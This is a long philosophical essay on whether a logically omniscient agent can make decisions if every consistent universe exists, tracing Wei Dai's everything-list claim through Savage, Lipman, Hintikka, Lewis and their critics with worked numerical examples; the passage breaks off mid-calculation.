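# Logical non-omniscience in decision theory: choosing when every consistent universe exists

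## The claim and the concepts it rests on

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between options when it does not know everything that affects the result. The standard version represents the agent's uncertainty with probabilities and recommends the option with the best average result. The agent can be uncertain about tomorrow's weather or another player's cards, but not about logic or mathematics, because an agent in the standard theory has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows, however long the proof. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience.

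No real person is logically omniscient, and the usual objection is that the theory requires too much of its agents. In August 2002 the cryptographer Wei Dai raised a different problem. He wrote that if reality is a multiverse containing every logically consistent universe, logical omniscience makes decisions impossible, so a decision theory for such a multiverse has to assume that the agent lacks it. If he is right, a perfect reasoner would be unable to choose where a weaker one could, which is odd because extra knowledge usually makes choosing easier.

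### Where the claim comes from

The claim grew out of a mailing list. Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, invited people to discuss "the idea that all possible universes exist", and the list became known as the everything-list. The invitation, dated 15 January, suggested starting questions, such as what the set of all possible universes is and what probability a person should assign to being in a given universe. It also listed three papers as a basis for discussion, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark. None of the questions was about choosing, but the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a message by Dai titled "probability and decision theory" on 15 March 1998, which suggests that the subject came up within two months.

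Dai returned to the subject on 17 April 2002 in *decision theory papers* (Dai, 2002). He asked how many people on the list shared his interest in decision theory "as it relates to the all universes hypothesis" and recommended two papers. One was by the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that the probabilities in quantum theory follow from the rest of the theory together with the non-probabilistic part of decision theory. The other was by the economist Barton Lipman, who had built a model of agents that do not know all the consequences of what they know.

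H. J. Ruhl (2002) replied the same day, in *Re: decision theory papers*, that he found it "impossible to support the concept of a decision". He held that a universe reaches its next state either by computation from its present one or with the help of random input from outside, and that neither process leaves room for a decision. This sounds like Dai's claim, but it rests on the old worry that free will is impossible if every event is either determined or random. That worry applies equally whether there is one universe or infinitely many, and whether or not agents are omniscient.

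By July the discussion had reached puzzles about copying people. Hal Finney (2002), in *Re: being inside a universe*, asked whether decision theory could constrain the choices of someone about to become two people, one facing something good and the other something bad. He asked whether that person should treat the prospect as a fifty-fifty mixture of the two, and thought the theory might help even if it could support only weaker claims than that.

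Dai made the claim in "a framework for multiverse decision theory", a message that the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 11 August 2002. He set out a scheme for choosing in a multiverse and explained why it was more complicated than the causal decision theory of the philosopher James Joyce. In Dai's scheme, the agent does not know which universe it is in and lacks logical omniscience. The claim is his reason for adding the second complication, which he modelled on Lipman's paper. He stated the claim in one sentence and did not derive it. His next two threads, on 12 and 13 August, dealt with modal logic and a puzzle about counting observers, and his opening messages there do not derive it either.

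### States, acts and consequences

The claim that no decision is possible depends on what counts as a decision. The usual account comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who developed it in the 1950s. On the standard interpretation, a state of the world is a complete and consistent description of a way the world might be. A consequence is what the agent ends up with. An act is a function from states to consequences, so it assigns a consequence to every state, including those that never occur.

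A farmer can cut the hay today or wait a week, and the night may be dry or wet. The numbers in the table are utilities, which measure how good each result is for the farmer.

| Act | Dry night | Wet night |
|---|---|---|
| Cut today | 10 | 0 |
| Wait | 6 | 6 |

The expected utility of an act $a$ is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probability $P(s)$ of each state $s$:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,u(a(s))$$

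If the farmer gives rain that night a probability of 0.3, cutting scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and waiting scores 6, so the farmer should cut. If the probability of rain is above 0.4, waiting is better.

If the farmer becomes certain of a dry night, the sum has only one term. Cutting scores 10 and waiting scores 6, so the farmer cuts. Knowing the state makes the choice easy, but there is still a choice, because "dry night" leaves open what the farmer does. Savage's setting depends on this, so "complete" in the definition of a state has to mean complete apart from the agent's own act. Otherwise, only one act would fit each state.

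That exception makes no difference for a hayfield, but it matters for a full description of every universe, because the agent lives in one of those universes and its act is one of the details. This difference, more than the size of the multiverse, is why Dai's claim might be true.

### A reality that contains every consistent universe

Tegmark's *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* (1998) states the all-universes hypothesis most sharply of the papers that Dai listed that year. Its single postulate is that everything that exists mathematically also exists physically. A mathematical structure, in Tegmark's sense, is a collection of abstract entities with relations between them. The names of the entities do not matter, so "even" and "odd" under addition form the same structure as 0 and 1 under addition modulo two. Tegmark takes his standard for mathematical existence,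 freedom from contradiction, from the mathematician David Hilbert. A structure exists mathematically if its axioms never allow a proof of both a statement and its negation. Tegmark notes that his postulate resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's "principle of fecundity", on which all logically acceptable worlds exist, but thinks that his own version avoids the vagueness of "logically acceptable".

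His motive is a dislike of arbitrariness. A theory on which only some consistent structures are physically real has to explain why those exist and the others don't. In our universe, for example, the proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron, but a universe where the ratio is 1,996 looks just as consistent. A theory on which all consistent structures exist has no free parameters to explain. The whole collection may even be simpler than a typical member. For comparison, a very short computer program can list all the integers, whereas most single integers take a long string of digits to write down.

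Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*, reached the same multiverse by assuming an external reality wholly independent of humans. A complete description of that reality has to make sense to aliens or computers that share none of our concepts. So it can contain only bare labels and the relations between them, and he argues that anything with such a description is a mathematical structure. *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014), a review of his case, notes that the argument establishes at most what our own reality is. Getting the other universes also requires Platonism about mathematics, the view that all possible mathematical structures exist. The reviewer accepts this view, but many philosophers do not. Tegmark says that the other universes are "not optional" once ours is a structure, but that follows only if one already grants that the other structures exist mathematically. None of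 this counts against Dai's claim, which concerns only what follows if every consistent universe exists.

The hypothesis is narrower than "anything goes". Tegmark argues that the sentence "God created Adam and Eve", without what the words suggest to human readers, describes only a set of three elements with one relation, and that such a structure contains no omnipotent being. The physicist Don Page objected that structures can contradict one another, for example about whether spacetime exists, and so cannot all be real. Tegmark replies that structures assert nothing, so there is no contradiction if one universe contains spacetime and another lacks it. In the 2007 paper he also suggests that only computable and decidable structures exist, a much smaller collection than his 1998 postulate allows.

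The claim that every consistent universe exists differs from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that interpretation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* explains, a world at a given moment has one past and many futures. The futures differ in what happens, but they all obey the same equations. In Tegmark's ranking of multiverses, quantum branches are Level III, above regions of space too distant to see (Level I) and regions with different physical constants (Level II). All of these belong to one mathematical structure. The fundamental equations vary only at Level IV.

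Tegmark draws the line with a precise definition, calling a structure reducible if its elements fall into two groups with no relation between any member of one and any member of the other. The structure that contains the quantum branches is irreducible, because mathematical relations connect the branches even when no observer can pass between them. A structure made by combining two Level IV universes is reducible, because no relation connects them, and nothing an agent does in one affects the other.

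Dai's claim depends most on how much a reasoner could learn without observation. The laws of quantum mechanics can't be derived from logic alone, so a perfect logician who believed in many worlds would still need observations to learn which equations hold and therefore which branches exist. If every consistent universe exists, no observation is needed to learn which universes there are. Tegmark writes that "an infinitely intelligent mathematician" could in principle derive all the properties of all the universes, including what their inhabitants perceive. The inhabitants would need observation only to learn which universe is theirs. His 1998 paper lists this as a source of uncertainty that remains even when the theory is complete.

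### Logical omniscience and the box

Tegmark's mathematician is, in effect, logically omniscient. In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, Lipman (1999) defines logical omniscience as knowing all the logical implications of what one knows, and illustrates it with a choice between $100 and a box. A formula on a blackboard specifies the box's contents. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and holds $200 otherwise. Lipman supposes that the digit is not 1, and that the agent can read the formula and has all the textbooks needed to understand it. The question is whether the agent knows what is in the box.

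In the standard theory, an agent who knows the axioms of arithmetic and the rules of inference also knows every theorem that follows from them. This is because of how the theory defines a state. An agent knows something if it is true in every state to which the agent gives nonzero probability, so the axioms and rules hold in all of those states. Let $T$ be a theorem that follows from them. States are complete, so either $T$ or its negation is true in each one. A state where the negation was true would contradict the axioms, and states must be consistent. So $T$ is true in every state the agent considers possible, and the agent knows it. This holds however long the proof of $T$ is, and even if no one has ever found it.

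"The digit is not 1" is a theorem of this kind, so it holds in every consistent state in which the square root of 2 has its usual meaning. Savage's theory treats the box as a function from states to amounts of money. Its value is $200 in every state, so it is the same function as the offer of $200 in cash. Under the theory, an agent who preferred the $100 would therefore appear to be turning down free money.

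A real person facing the blackboard with no idea what the digit is might reasonably give each of the ten possibilities a probability of 0.1. If utility is proportional to money, the box is then worth 0.1 × $0 + 0.9 × $200 = $180 to that person. Both this person and the omniscient agent prefer the box to $100, but if the cash offer were $190, the omniscient agent would still take the box and the person would take the cash. A very cautious person who understands the rules might take even the $100.

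Lipman's point applies to more than digits. He says it is the same as economists' long-standing objection that real people cannot compute the best action in a complicated model. Such a person knows the model but not the best action, even though the best action follows from the model.

Logical omniscience covers only what follows from the agent's knowledge, and this limit matters for a multiverse of mathematical structures. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. The hypothesis can therefore be true in one consistent state and false in another, and an agent who knows only the axioms and their consequences can be unsure of it. Dai's claim needs an agent whose knowledge settles what the universes contain. Tegmark's later restriction to decidable structures would help, since it is meant to exclude structures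 with undecidable statements of this sort.

### Hintikka's dilemma

The standard theory cannot represent the agent's uncertainty about the digit without changing its states. According to Lipman, the logician Jaakko Hintikka recognized in 1975 that anyone who models knowledge with states of the world must accept either that the agent knows all the logical consequences of its knowledge or that some of the states are logically impossible. Hintikka called such states "impossible possible worlds". They could not occur, but they belong in the model because the agent has not ruled them out.

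An impossible state, unlike a merely false one, cannot be described coherently. If the night turns out dry, "wet night" was a false description of the world, but it involved no contradiction. A square root of 2 that is defined as usual but has a different 10,000th digit does involve one. Yet the agent who values the box at $180 assigns one tenth of its probability to a state in which the box is empty, even though the box is empty in no consistent state.

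The agent also cannot reason freely within such a state, because in ordinary logic a statement and its negation together imply every statement. Tegmark's 1998 paper cites this as a theorem of Boolean algebra, the simplest of the formal systems he considers. An agent that draws all the consequences of "the digit is 1" and of the definition of the square root will conclude that the box is empty, that it holds $200, and that it holds a million dollars. To represent the agent's doubt, the state's description must leave out some of its own consequences. It must include the empty box and omit the calculation that refutes it. Some impossible states are therefore incomplete, meaning that certain statements are neither true nor false in them.

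In a 1967 passage that Lipman quotes, Savage asked whether one could free his theory from the assumption of logical omniscience or whether the attempt would lead to paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but am unable to demonstrate". Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both of Hintikka's solutions to the problem fail. He argues that Max Cresswell's solution can be repaired, but that it then collapses into an account on which knowledge is a matter of sentences, a kind of account that defenders of possible worlds often criticise.

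Dai accepts impossible states. The agent in his framework spreads its probability over descriptions of the whole multiverse, some of which may be inconsistent. Most people who accept such states do so for realism, and they can return to a logically omniscient agent whenever they want a simpler model. If Dai's claim is true, that simpler model doesn't work for an agent who believes that every consistent universe exists, because a logically omniscient agent with that belief would have no decisions to make.

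## The argument step by step

Dai gave no derivation of his claim, so the premises below are a reconstruction for testing it. He may have had other reasons in mind.

1. Every logically consistent universe exists, and nothing else does. Which universes exist, and what happens in each, is therefore a matter of logic.
2. The agent is logically omniscient and knows that the first premise is true. It therefore gives one multiverse description probability 1 and all the others probability 0.
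3. To choose between two options, an agent has to compare what would be the case if it took one with what would be the case if it took the other.

If all three are true, the agent cannot choose, because the comparison always fails. How it fails depends on whether the facts that define the agent also determine what it does.

### What the premises assume

The first premise is false if logic leaves some fact about the multiverse open, and measure might be such a fact. In 2001 the usual view on the everything-list was that all possible universes exist and that each has a measure, a weight that works like a probability. If logic doesn't fix the weights, two descriptions of the multiverse can differ only in the weights they assign. Even a logically omniscient agent can then be unsure which description is right. Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, proposed instead that "all possible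 universes exist, period". On his proposal a universe's weight only expresses how much a person cares about it, so there is no fact about the weights to be unsure of. Finney had argued earlier in the same exchange that measure has to be more than a label, because otherwise the multiverse model yields no predictions. Anyone who agrees with Finney must add to the first premise that logic fixes the measure too.

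A weaker premise is enough for an agent whose preferences cover every consistent structure, because it faces the same argument even if Tegmark is wrong about what is real. In June 2002, two months before he made the claim, Dai wrote that we need not assume that anything exists physically, since we could be living inside a mathematical structure. Dai (2006) applied this idea to choice in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*. He argued that a decision-maker cannot tell which of the structures containing it exist physically, and he saw no reason why it must not care about the ones that don't.

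The second premise limits what an agent can learn from observation. In February 2003 Dai described a faulty computer that prints what should be the millionth binary digit of pi, but prints the wrong digit in 1% of the branches of the multiverse. Someone who sees a 0, and can't do the calculation, has to guess the digit, with a reward for being right and an equally severe punishment for being wrong. Before looking, they would give 0 a probability of 0.5. A person who cares only about their own future then raises it to 0.99 and guesses 0. According to Dai, a person who cares about everyone in a timeless multiverse leaves it at 0.5, but also guesses 0, because 99% of their copies see a 0 if the digit is 0 and only 1% do if it is 1. For this second person, only calculation can change the probability of a mathematical statement, and observation bears only on how many copies are in the same position.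 A logically omniscient agent knows the digit before seeing the printout, which only narrows down which branch it is in.

The third premise involves comparing options across a whole multiverse, which is a stranger task than it seems. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, imagined an oracle that pursues some goal by answering questions. It simulates all possible worlds and finds every significant instance of itself that is considering the same question. For each possible answer, it works out roughly what the whole multiverse would be like if all those instances gave that answer, then gives the answer with the best result. But if the simulations are complete, they already include each instance's answer, and none of them shows what would have happened if all the instances had answered differently. Dai's oracle avoids this problem only if its simulations stop before the instances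 answer.

### Either both options happen or only one can

Suppose the agent has two options. Its memories, perceptions and reasoning rules define it, and anything in the multiverse that fits this definition counts as an instance of the agent. The definition is consistent with either both options or only one. If it were consistent with neither, the agent would take neither, and there would be no choice to explain.

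In the first horn of the dilemma, the definition is consistent with both options. The agent then takes option 1 in one consistent universe and option 2 in another, and by the first premise both universes exist. The agent cannot create or prevent either universe, so the multiverse is the same whatever the agent does. *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (Cresswell 2005) answers a related argument in moral philosophy, that if all possible worlds are real, failing to do good does not matter because a counterpart in another world does it instead. Most replies to the first horn hold that an agent can still care about which universe is its own.

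On the second horn, the definition is consistent with only one option, so it entails that the agent takes that option. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own definition therefore knows what it will do. The other option occurs in no universe, so asking what would happen if the agent took it means asking what would happen if a contradiction were true. A conditional with an impossible antecedent is called a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs an account of counterpossibles. Dai instead argued in 2006 that an agent can't deduce its own decisions, because one could then build a program that deduces its own output and does the opposite.

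An agent with more than two options can face both problems at once. If its definition rules out option 3 but allows options 1 and 2, then option 3 is impossible and options 1 and 2 both happen.

### A multiverse of two universes

For example, suppose an agent has to output either 1 or 2. A universe in which it outputs 1 contains 10 units of value, and a universe in which it outputs 2 contains 4.

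Suppose first that both outputs are consistent with the agent's definition. Then both universes exist, and the multiverse contains 10 + 4 = 14 units of value. If the agent asks how much value there would be if it output 1, the answer is 14, and it is the same for output 2.

The argument does not depend on adding up the values. An agent that cared about the average would get 7 for either output, and one that cared only about the worst universe would get 4 for either. The outputs would also tie for an agent that likes variety, or one that faces infinitely many universes with no finite total. The multiverse is the same whichever output the agent chooses, so any way of valuing a whole multiverse ranks the two outputs equally.

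The tie depends on the agent being certain of the all-universes hypothesis. Suppose it gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and otherwise believes there is a single universe, worth 10 if it outputs 1 and 4 if it outputs 2. Output 1 then scores 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 10 = 13.6, and output 2 scores 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 4 = 13. The agent now has a reason to output 1, but only because the hypothesis might be false.

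Suppose instead that the agent is a fixed program that outputs 1. Only the universe with 10 units exists. A universe in which this program outputs 2 would be logically inconsistent, so the figure of 4 does not describe anything in the multiverse.

The standard formula has no value to offer for output 2 either. A multiverse description includes the agent's output, so the agent can't hold the description fixed and vary the act, as Savage's farmer could. It has to restrict attention to the descriptions in which it outputs 2 and take the average over those. Writing $u(s)$ for the total value in description $s$, the calculation is

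$$EU(\text{output 2}) = \frac{\sum_s P(s \text{ and output 2})\,u(s)}{P(\text{output 2})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

The agent is certain that it outputs 1, so output 2 has probability zero and the fraction is undefined. Output 2 therefore has no score, not even a low one, and the agent cannot rank output 1 above it. Dai's own formula also uses probabilities conditional on the agent's action, and it has the same problem.

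A puzzle in Dai's 2001 message shows how easy it is to miss this. He supposed that there are only two logically possible universes, both deterministic, with measures of 0.9 and 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment comes out as "a" in the universe with the larger measure and "b" in the other. Before the experiment, a person who exists in both universes can bet $10 on "a" at even odds. The standard answer is to bet, since the weighted gain is 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8. Dai asked why the weights should matter to someone who cares only about the second universe. But his description leaves out whether the person bets. If there are only two universes, each already includes the person's choice. If betting and refusing are both consistent, there are four universes, and the person wins $10 in one, loses $10 in another and refuses the bet in the other two, whatever anyone decides.

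### Choosing without knowing one's own output

The fixed program can compare its options if it has not yet worked out what it will output. Suppose it knows that output 1 would bring 10 and output 2 would bring 4, and gives each output a probability of 0.5. One of the two descriptions it is considering is inconsistent, so it is an impossible state of the kind that Hintikka allowed, but the program has not found the contradiction. Its calculation gives

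$$EU(\text{output 1}) = \frac{0.5 \times 10}{0.5} = 10, \qquad EU(\text{output 2}) = \frac{0.5 \times 4}{0.5} = 4$$

So the program outputs 1. This is the only output consistent with its definition, partly because the definition has the program make this comparison and act on the result.

The result doesn't depend on the figure of 0.5. If the program gives output 2 a probability of one in a billion, the value of output 2 is still 4, because the probability cancels. The value is undefined only if the probability is exactly zero. The program therefore needs only a little uncertainty to compare its options, but it must be uncertain about which output it will give. A program that knew its own output and was unsure only of the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 would be as unable to choose as an omniscient one. On the second horn, then, a lack of logical omniscience is necessary for choosing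 but not sufficient.

An agent that knows both universes exist counts 14 units for either output, even if it is unsure what it will do. To have a reason to prefer one output, it would also have to doubt that both are consistent with its definition.

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, later built a decision theory around a program that is ignorant in this way. The program, S, is the decision algorithm of an AI and has to return some output for a given input. To choose between outputs Y and Z, S compares how any program that calls it as a subroutine would run after receiving each one. Since S is not logically omniscient, it can't be certain how the run will go. Dai therefore assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which supplies probabilities for the possible runs under each output, and he leaves open how such a subroutine would work. He also considers the case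 where every mathematical structure exists. S then tries to "optimize" all of mathematics, or at least those parts that depend logically on its output and that it can reason about. This assumes that some parts do depend on its output, which is true for the fixed program but not for the agent whose two outputs both occur.

### Three meanings of "no decision"

The conclusion that an omniscient agent cannot make decisions could mean that it has no uncertainty, that its options don't differ in value, or that it has no alternative to what it does. The example gives different numbers for each meaning.

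| Situation | Value of output 1 | Value of output 2 | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is certain of everything except its output | 10 | 4 | Choose output 1 |
| Both universes exist | 14 | 14 | Pick either, with no reason to prefer one |
| The agent knows that it is a program that outputs 1 | 10 | Undefined | Make no comparison |

If the second premise only removed the agent's uncertainty, it would make choosing easier. Finney recalled that before he began reading Joyce's book on decision theory, in July 2002, the subject had "seemed trivial: pick the best outcome!" That is about right for choices under certainty, and the theory is useful mainly because people are so rarely certain.

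A tie is more serious, but it still leaves the agent with two options. Decision theory permits a shopper facing two identical tins of soup to take either. If every choice an agent faced were like this, its decisions would be pointless but still possible.

When there is no alternative, the agent doesn't even face a tie, because a tie needs two equal values and one is missing. This seems the best reading of what Dai meant. He concluded that decisions are impossible, which is stronger than saying that they don't matter. His remedy was to remove the agent's logical omniscience, which works for an agent that would otherwise know its own output, but not for one that knows that both of its options occur. He also treated the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in as a separate complication, with its own justification. But he wrote only one sentence on the point, so he may also have had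 the tie in mind.

### Why ordinary decision theory escapes

Economists and philosophers have modeled logically omniscient agents for decades without finding that these agents cannot choose, because two features of their models prevent the problem.

Most of the relevant facts are contingent, meaning logic does not settle them. A logically omniscient farmer can do any calculation about hay and rainfall, but can't deduce whether it will rain that night.

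The other feature, and the one that matters, is that Savage's states leave the act open as a free variable. The farmer who was certain of a dry night could no longer rely on the state being contingent, but could still choose. A farmer who knew from the start that they would wait would be in the same position as the fixed program.

A logically omniscient agent could also have no alternative in a single universe, if it knew its own program and its input. The all-universes hypothesis adds a problem for an agent whose definition leaves its act open. In a single universe, that agent has an ordinary choice, because it can make one thing happen instead of another. If every consistent universe exists, both things happen, so the agent has alternatives, but they are tied.

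Deterministic laws of nature create a milder version of the difficulty. *Decision-making under determinism* describes a scientist who has strong evidence that a deterministic statement L gives the fundamental laws of nature. Lowering an arm signals that L is true, and raising it signals that L is false. The scientist wants to give a true signal and should apparently lower the arm. But if L is true and the scientist lowers the arm, then L is false in any possible situation with the same distant past and a raised arm, so raising it would also have given a true signal. This is a problem for some decision theories, but raising the arm is not a contradiction, because the scientist can coherently imagine a universe with different laws. On the all-universes hypothesis that universe exists, and if someone in it fits the scientist's definition, the scientist again faces a multiverse in which both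 signals occur.

### Ruhl's doubt about decisions

Ruhl rejected the concept of a decision four months before Dai made his claim. He described two ways a universe could reach its next state, computation and random input from outside, and these closely match the two horns. If an agent's next state is computed from its present one, and its definition includes its present state and the rule, only one option is consistent. If the next state depends on random input, the definition leaves both options open, and both would presumably occur in Ruhl's collection of universes, which he thought must contain both kinds of universe.

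His reason is different, however, as the ignorant program shows. The program compares 10 with 4 and outputs 1 because 10 is larger. Ruhl would say that it has decided nothing, since any apparent selection of a next state "is already the next state" and must itself have come about by computation or by noise. For him, a decision would have to be a third way for a universe to move forward, and ignorance could not provide one. The third premise requires only that the agent compare its options, which a deterministic program can do. Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, defends a view of this kind, on which genuine choice is compatible with a mechanical and even deterministic universe. If he is right, Ruhl's objection fails. The dilemma is unaffected, because it does not depend on computed choices being unreal.

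## Whether not knowing where one is leaves something to decide

On the first horn, the agent's definition allows both options, and each occurs in some universe. A logically omniscient agent knows this, but it may not know which of those universes it is in, just as someone with a perfect map of a city can still be lost. The instance that outputs 1 and the instance that outputs 2 have the same memories, perceptions and reasoning rules, so the agent can't tell from these which instance it is.

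This location uncertainty gives some agents a reason to choose. Suppose the agent in the two-universe example cares only about its own universe. If it outputs 1, it is in the universe with 10 units of value, and if it outputs 2, it is in the universe with 4, so it prefers to output 1. If the agent instead cares about the total across both universes, that total is 14 either way, and finding out where it is would not change that.

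Let $v_i$ be the value in universe $i$, and let $P(i \mid a)$ be the probability that the agent is in universe $i$ given that it takes act $a$. The two agents use different formulas:

$$V_{\text{own}}(a) = \sum_i P(i \mid a)\,v_i, \qquad V_{\text{total}}(a) = \sum_i v_i$$

The act appears only in the first formula. An agent that uses that formula need not be selfish. It may care equally about everyone in its universe, as long as it doesn't care in the same way about people in other universes. But it must be unsure of its location until it acts. If it already knew it was in the universe with 10 units, it would also know it outputs 1, and it would face the problem of the second horn.

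### Adams's objection to Lewis

Philosophers argued about a similar problem long before the everything-list existed. Bricker (2014) explains in *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds* that philosophers in many fields used possible worlds to analyse concepts in the later twentieth century, which raised the question of what such worlds are. David Lewis answered with modal realism, the view that talk of possible worlds is literally true and that other worlds exist just as ours does. He held that the word "actual" works like "here", so the inhabitants of each world correctly call their own world actual. He also held that a person has counterparts, similar people in other worlds, some of whom do what that person decides not to do.

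Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, objected that the actual is more real than the merely possible, and not just from our point of view. He wrote that the difference between Henry Kissinger and the Wizard of Oz is more than a difference in their relations to us. He thought our value judgments reflect this. The sorrows of a fictional character may move us, but we don't think it bad that evils occur in a world that isn't actual. We strongly disapprove, however, of people who deliberately make evils actual. Adams asked what could be wrong with making evils actual if the same evils will occur in another world anyway, and doubted that Lewis's theory could give an ethically satisfying answer.

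Adams and Dai draw different conclusions from much the same difficulty. Adams assumes that our choices matter and treats the difficulty as an objection to Lewis's account of actuality. Dai accepts that every consistent universe exists and instead drops the assumption that the agent is logically omniscient.

### Lewis's reply

Lewis (1986) discusses the objection in a section of *On the Plurality of Worlds* called "A Road to Indifference?" A forum post by sordavie (2004), *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism*, quotes the main passage. Lewis says that the desire to live is egocentric, meaning that I want to have a certain property myself, and it is not enough that someone in some world has it. He accepts that "It will not matter to reality as a whole how you decide", since many people just like you will decide each way, but he says it still matters to you.

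Lewis also calls it futile to want the whole system of worlds to meet some condition, because the system could not have met different conditions. On his view, the first horn holds for an agent that cares about the total. In the example, the total had to be 14, so it is futile to want it to be higher. Wanting to be in the universe with 10 units is not futile in this way.

Cresswell finds the reply convincing for prudence. People who want to win a lottery know that someone else will win if they don't, but they want to win it themselves. But he thinks the reply is a strange thing to say about morality. It reminds him of the response to third-world poverty that we are responsible only for our own, which some people accept and others reject.

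Lewis could give the same answer for morality because he didn't think that morality was about totals. In a passage that Cresswell quotes, he wrote of evils in other worlds, "They aren't your evils." In *Reply to McMichael*, he had already called it a "strange doctrine" that only the total balance of good and evil matters to what ought to be the case. According to *What Would Lewis Do?*, he rejected consequentialism as everyday ethics and objected to all "universalistic" ethical systems, including utilitarianism. To give the same answer, someone who thinks that suffering matters equally wherever it occurs would have to explain why suffering in another universe is an exception.

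A second objection in Adams's paper applies to location uncertainty itself. He imagines writing down the prediction that people will land on Mars by 2100, and then its denial. Some possible worlds share our entire history up to that moment but differ on whether the landing happens. If the same Adams exists in all of them, none is his in particular when he writes, so he has no reason to prefer the prediction that is true in some of them to the one that is true in the others. Likewise, a single agent that exists in both universes until it acts can't be unsure which one it is in, because it is in both.

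Lewis avoids the problem about prediction by holding that each person exists in only one world and has counterparts in the others. The reply that appeals to uncertainty about location must similarly assume that the two instances are two agents and that neither knows which one it is. Adams was not convinced by Lewis's reasons for denying that one person can exist in several worlds, and thought that the problem about prediction gave Lewis an extra motive to deny it.

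### Heller's drowning children

In 2003 the philosopher Mark Heller made Adams's objection more vivid with cases that Cresswell quotes at length. In the first, a child called Righty is drowning, and only Roz can row out to save her. Roz would obviously be wrong to walk past.

The second case adds a distant planet where another child, Lefty, is drowning and only Lisa can help. Roz and Lisa begin in identical brain states. Each woman's choice to save the child would start with an electron in her brain going spin-up, and a choice not to would start with it going spin-down. By a law of nature, the two electrons always have opposite spins, so exactly one child will be saved whatever Roz does. Heller thinks that Roz may have no clear obligation to save Righty. He argues that modal realism would put everyone in this position, since a counterpart always does the good that a person fails to do.

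Anyone who counts only the number of children saved will agree that Roz's choice makes no difference. But the case is persuasive partly because both children are in the same universe, where moral theories commonly give distant people the same weight as near ones. It provides less support for the claim that Roz should care equally about children in other universes.

Cresswell replies that a theory about the nature of possibility should have no moral implications. He argues that whether someone has a particular obligation is contingent, whereas modal realism, if true, is necessarily true. Kristie Miller disagrees, citing Adams and Heller as examples of how a metaphysical theory, combined with an ethical one, can affect which actions are right.

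To support his reply, Cresswell adapts a rule from the philosopher Fred Feldman. Under this rule, an agent should do something if some world open to them where they do it is better than every world open to them where they don't. The rule works whatever worlds turn out to be. In the two-universe example it favours output 1, because 10 is more than 4. But it compares worlds one at a time without adding up their values, so an agent that cares about the total has no reason to accept it.

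Cresswell also argues that Heller misreads modal realism. When a modal realist says that Roz's counterpart will save the child if Roz doesn't, this means only that Roz could have saved the child. The counterpart's act makes Roz blameworthy rather than excusing her, because she could not be blamed for failing to do something impossible.

This may defend Lewis's view, but it doesn't help an agent that believes the all-universes hypothesis. Cresswell grants that the moral consequences would follow if the other worlds were disconnected parts of actual reality. Tegmark's postulate is about what exists physically, so it seems to describe such a reality.

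### Holding the other universe fixed

In a more recent reply, *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, Hill (2022) tries to give even an impartial agent a reason to choose by comparing the modal realist's situation to Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a person may take a closed box alone or together with an open box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Some philosophers recommend taking only the closed box, since people who do so almost always find the million. Others, including Lewis, recommend taking both, because the contents are already settled and the open box adds $1,000 whatever the closed one contains.

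Hill argues that if Lewis is right about Newcomb's problem, an act makes a difference even under modal realism, and a person should prevent an evil even though a counterpart will then allow one. A person cannot affect a counterpart in another world, and so can treat the counterpart's act as settled, like the contents of the closed box. This reasoning gives the following totals in the two-universe example.

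| | Other instance outputs 1 | Other instance outputs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| This agent outputs 1 | 20 | 14 |
| This agent outputs 2 | 14 | 8 |

Outputting 1 adds 6 units in either column. If the reasoning is sound, an agent that cares about the total should output 1, and the first horn fails regardless of what the agent values.

However, totals of 20 and 8 are impossible here. The example has exactly one universe for each output, so if this agent outputs 1, the other instance outputs 2. The predictor in Newcomb's problem could conceivably make a mistake, but here logic guarantees that the two outputs differ, and a logically omniscient agent knows it. To use the table, the agent must ask what the total would be if both instances output 2, which is a counterpossible. Hill's reply therefore needs the theory of counterpossibles that is missing on the second horn, because without one only the two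 totals of 14 remain.

May (2003), in *Quantum Decision Theory*, had made a similar argument on the everything-list about the branches of quantum mechanics. He wrote that causal decision theory gives no reason to take other branches into account, since no branch affects any other. He wanted to do the best he could in the only universe he would ever have contact with, and he assumed that his other versions were all doing the same in theirs. He thought that making a worse choice in the hope that one's copies will do likewise confuses causing good results with receiving good news.

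May's advice suits an agent that cares only about its own branch, but it isn't enough for an agent that cares about the total. That agent can't ignore the other universe, because the other universe's value depends on what the agent outputs. It is 4 if the agent outputs 1 and 10 if the agent outputs 2.

### Whether measure breaks the tie

Even if the agent should give the universes different measures, doing so changes the total but does not by itself make one output better. If the universe with 10 units has measure 0.9 and the universe with 4 units has measure 0.1, the weighted total is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, whichever output the agent gives.

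Dai's bet of December 2001 shows what measure can do. The usual calculation gives a person who bets $10 at even odds on "a", the result with a measure of 0.9, an expected gain of $8. But if betting and refusing are both consistent with the person's definition, both occur. Suppose that a share $q$ of the measure on each side of the experiment belongs to universes where the person bets. The weighted gain across the whole multiverse, in dollars, is then

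$$0.9q \times 10 - 0.1q \times 10 = 8q$$

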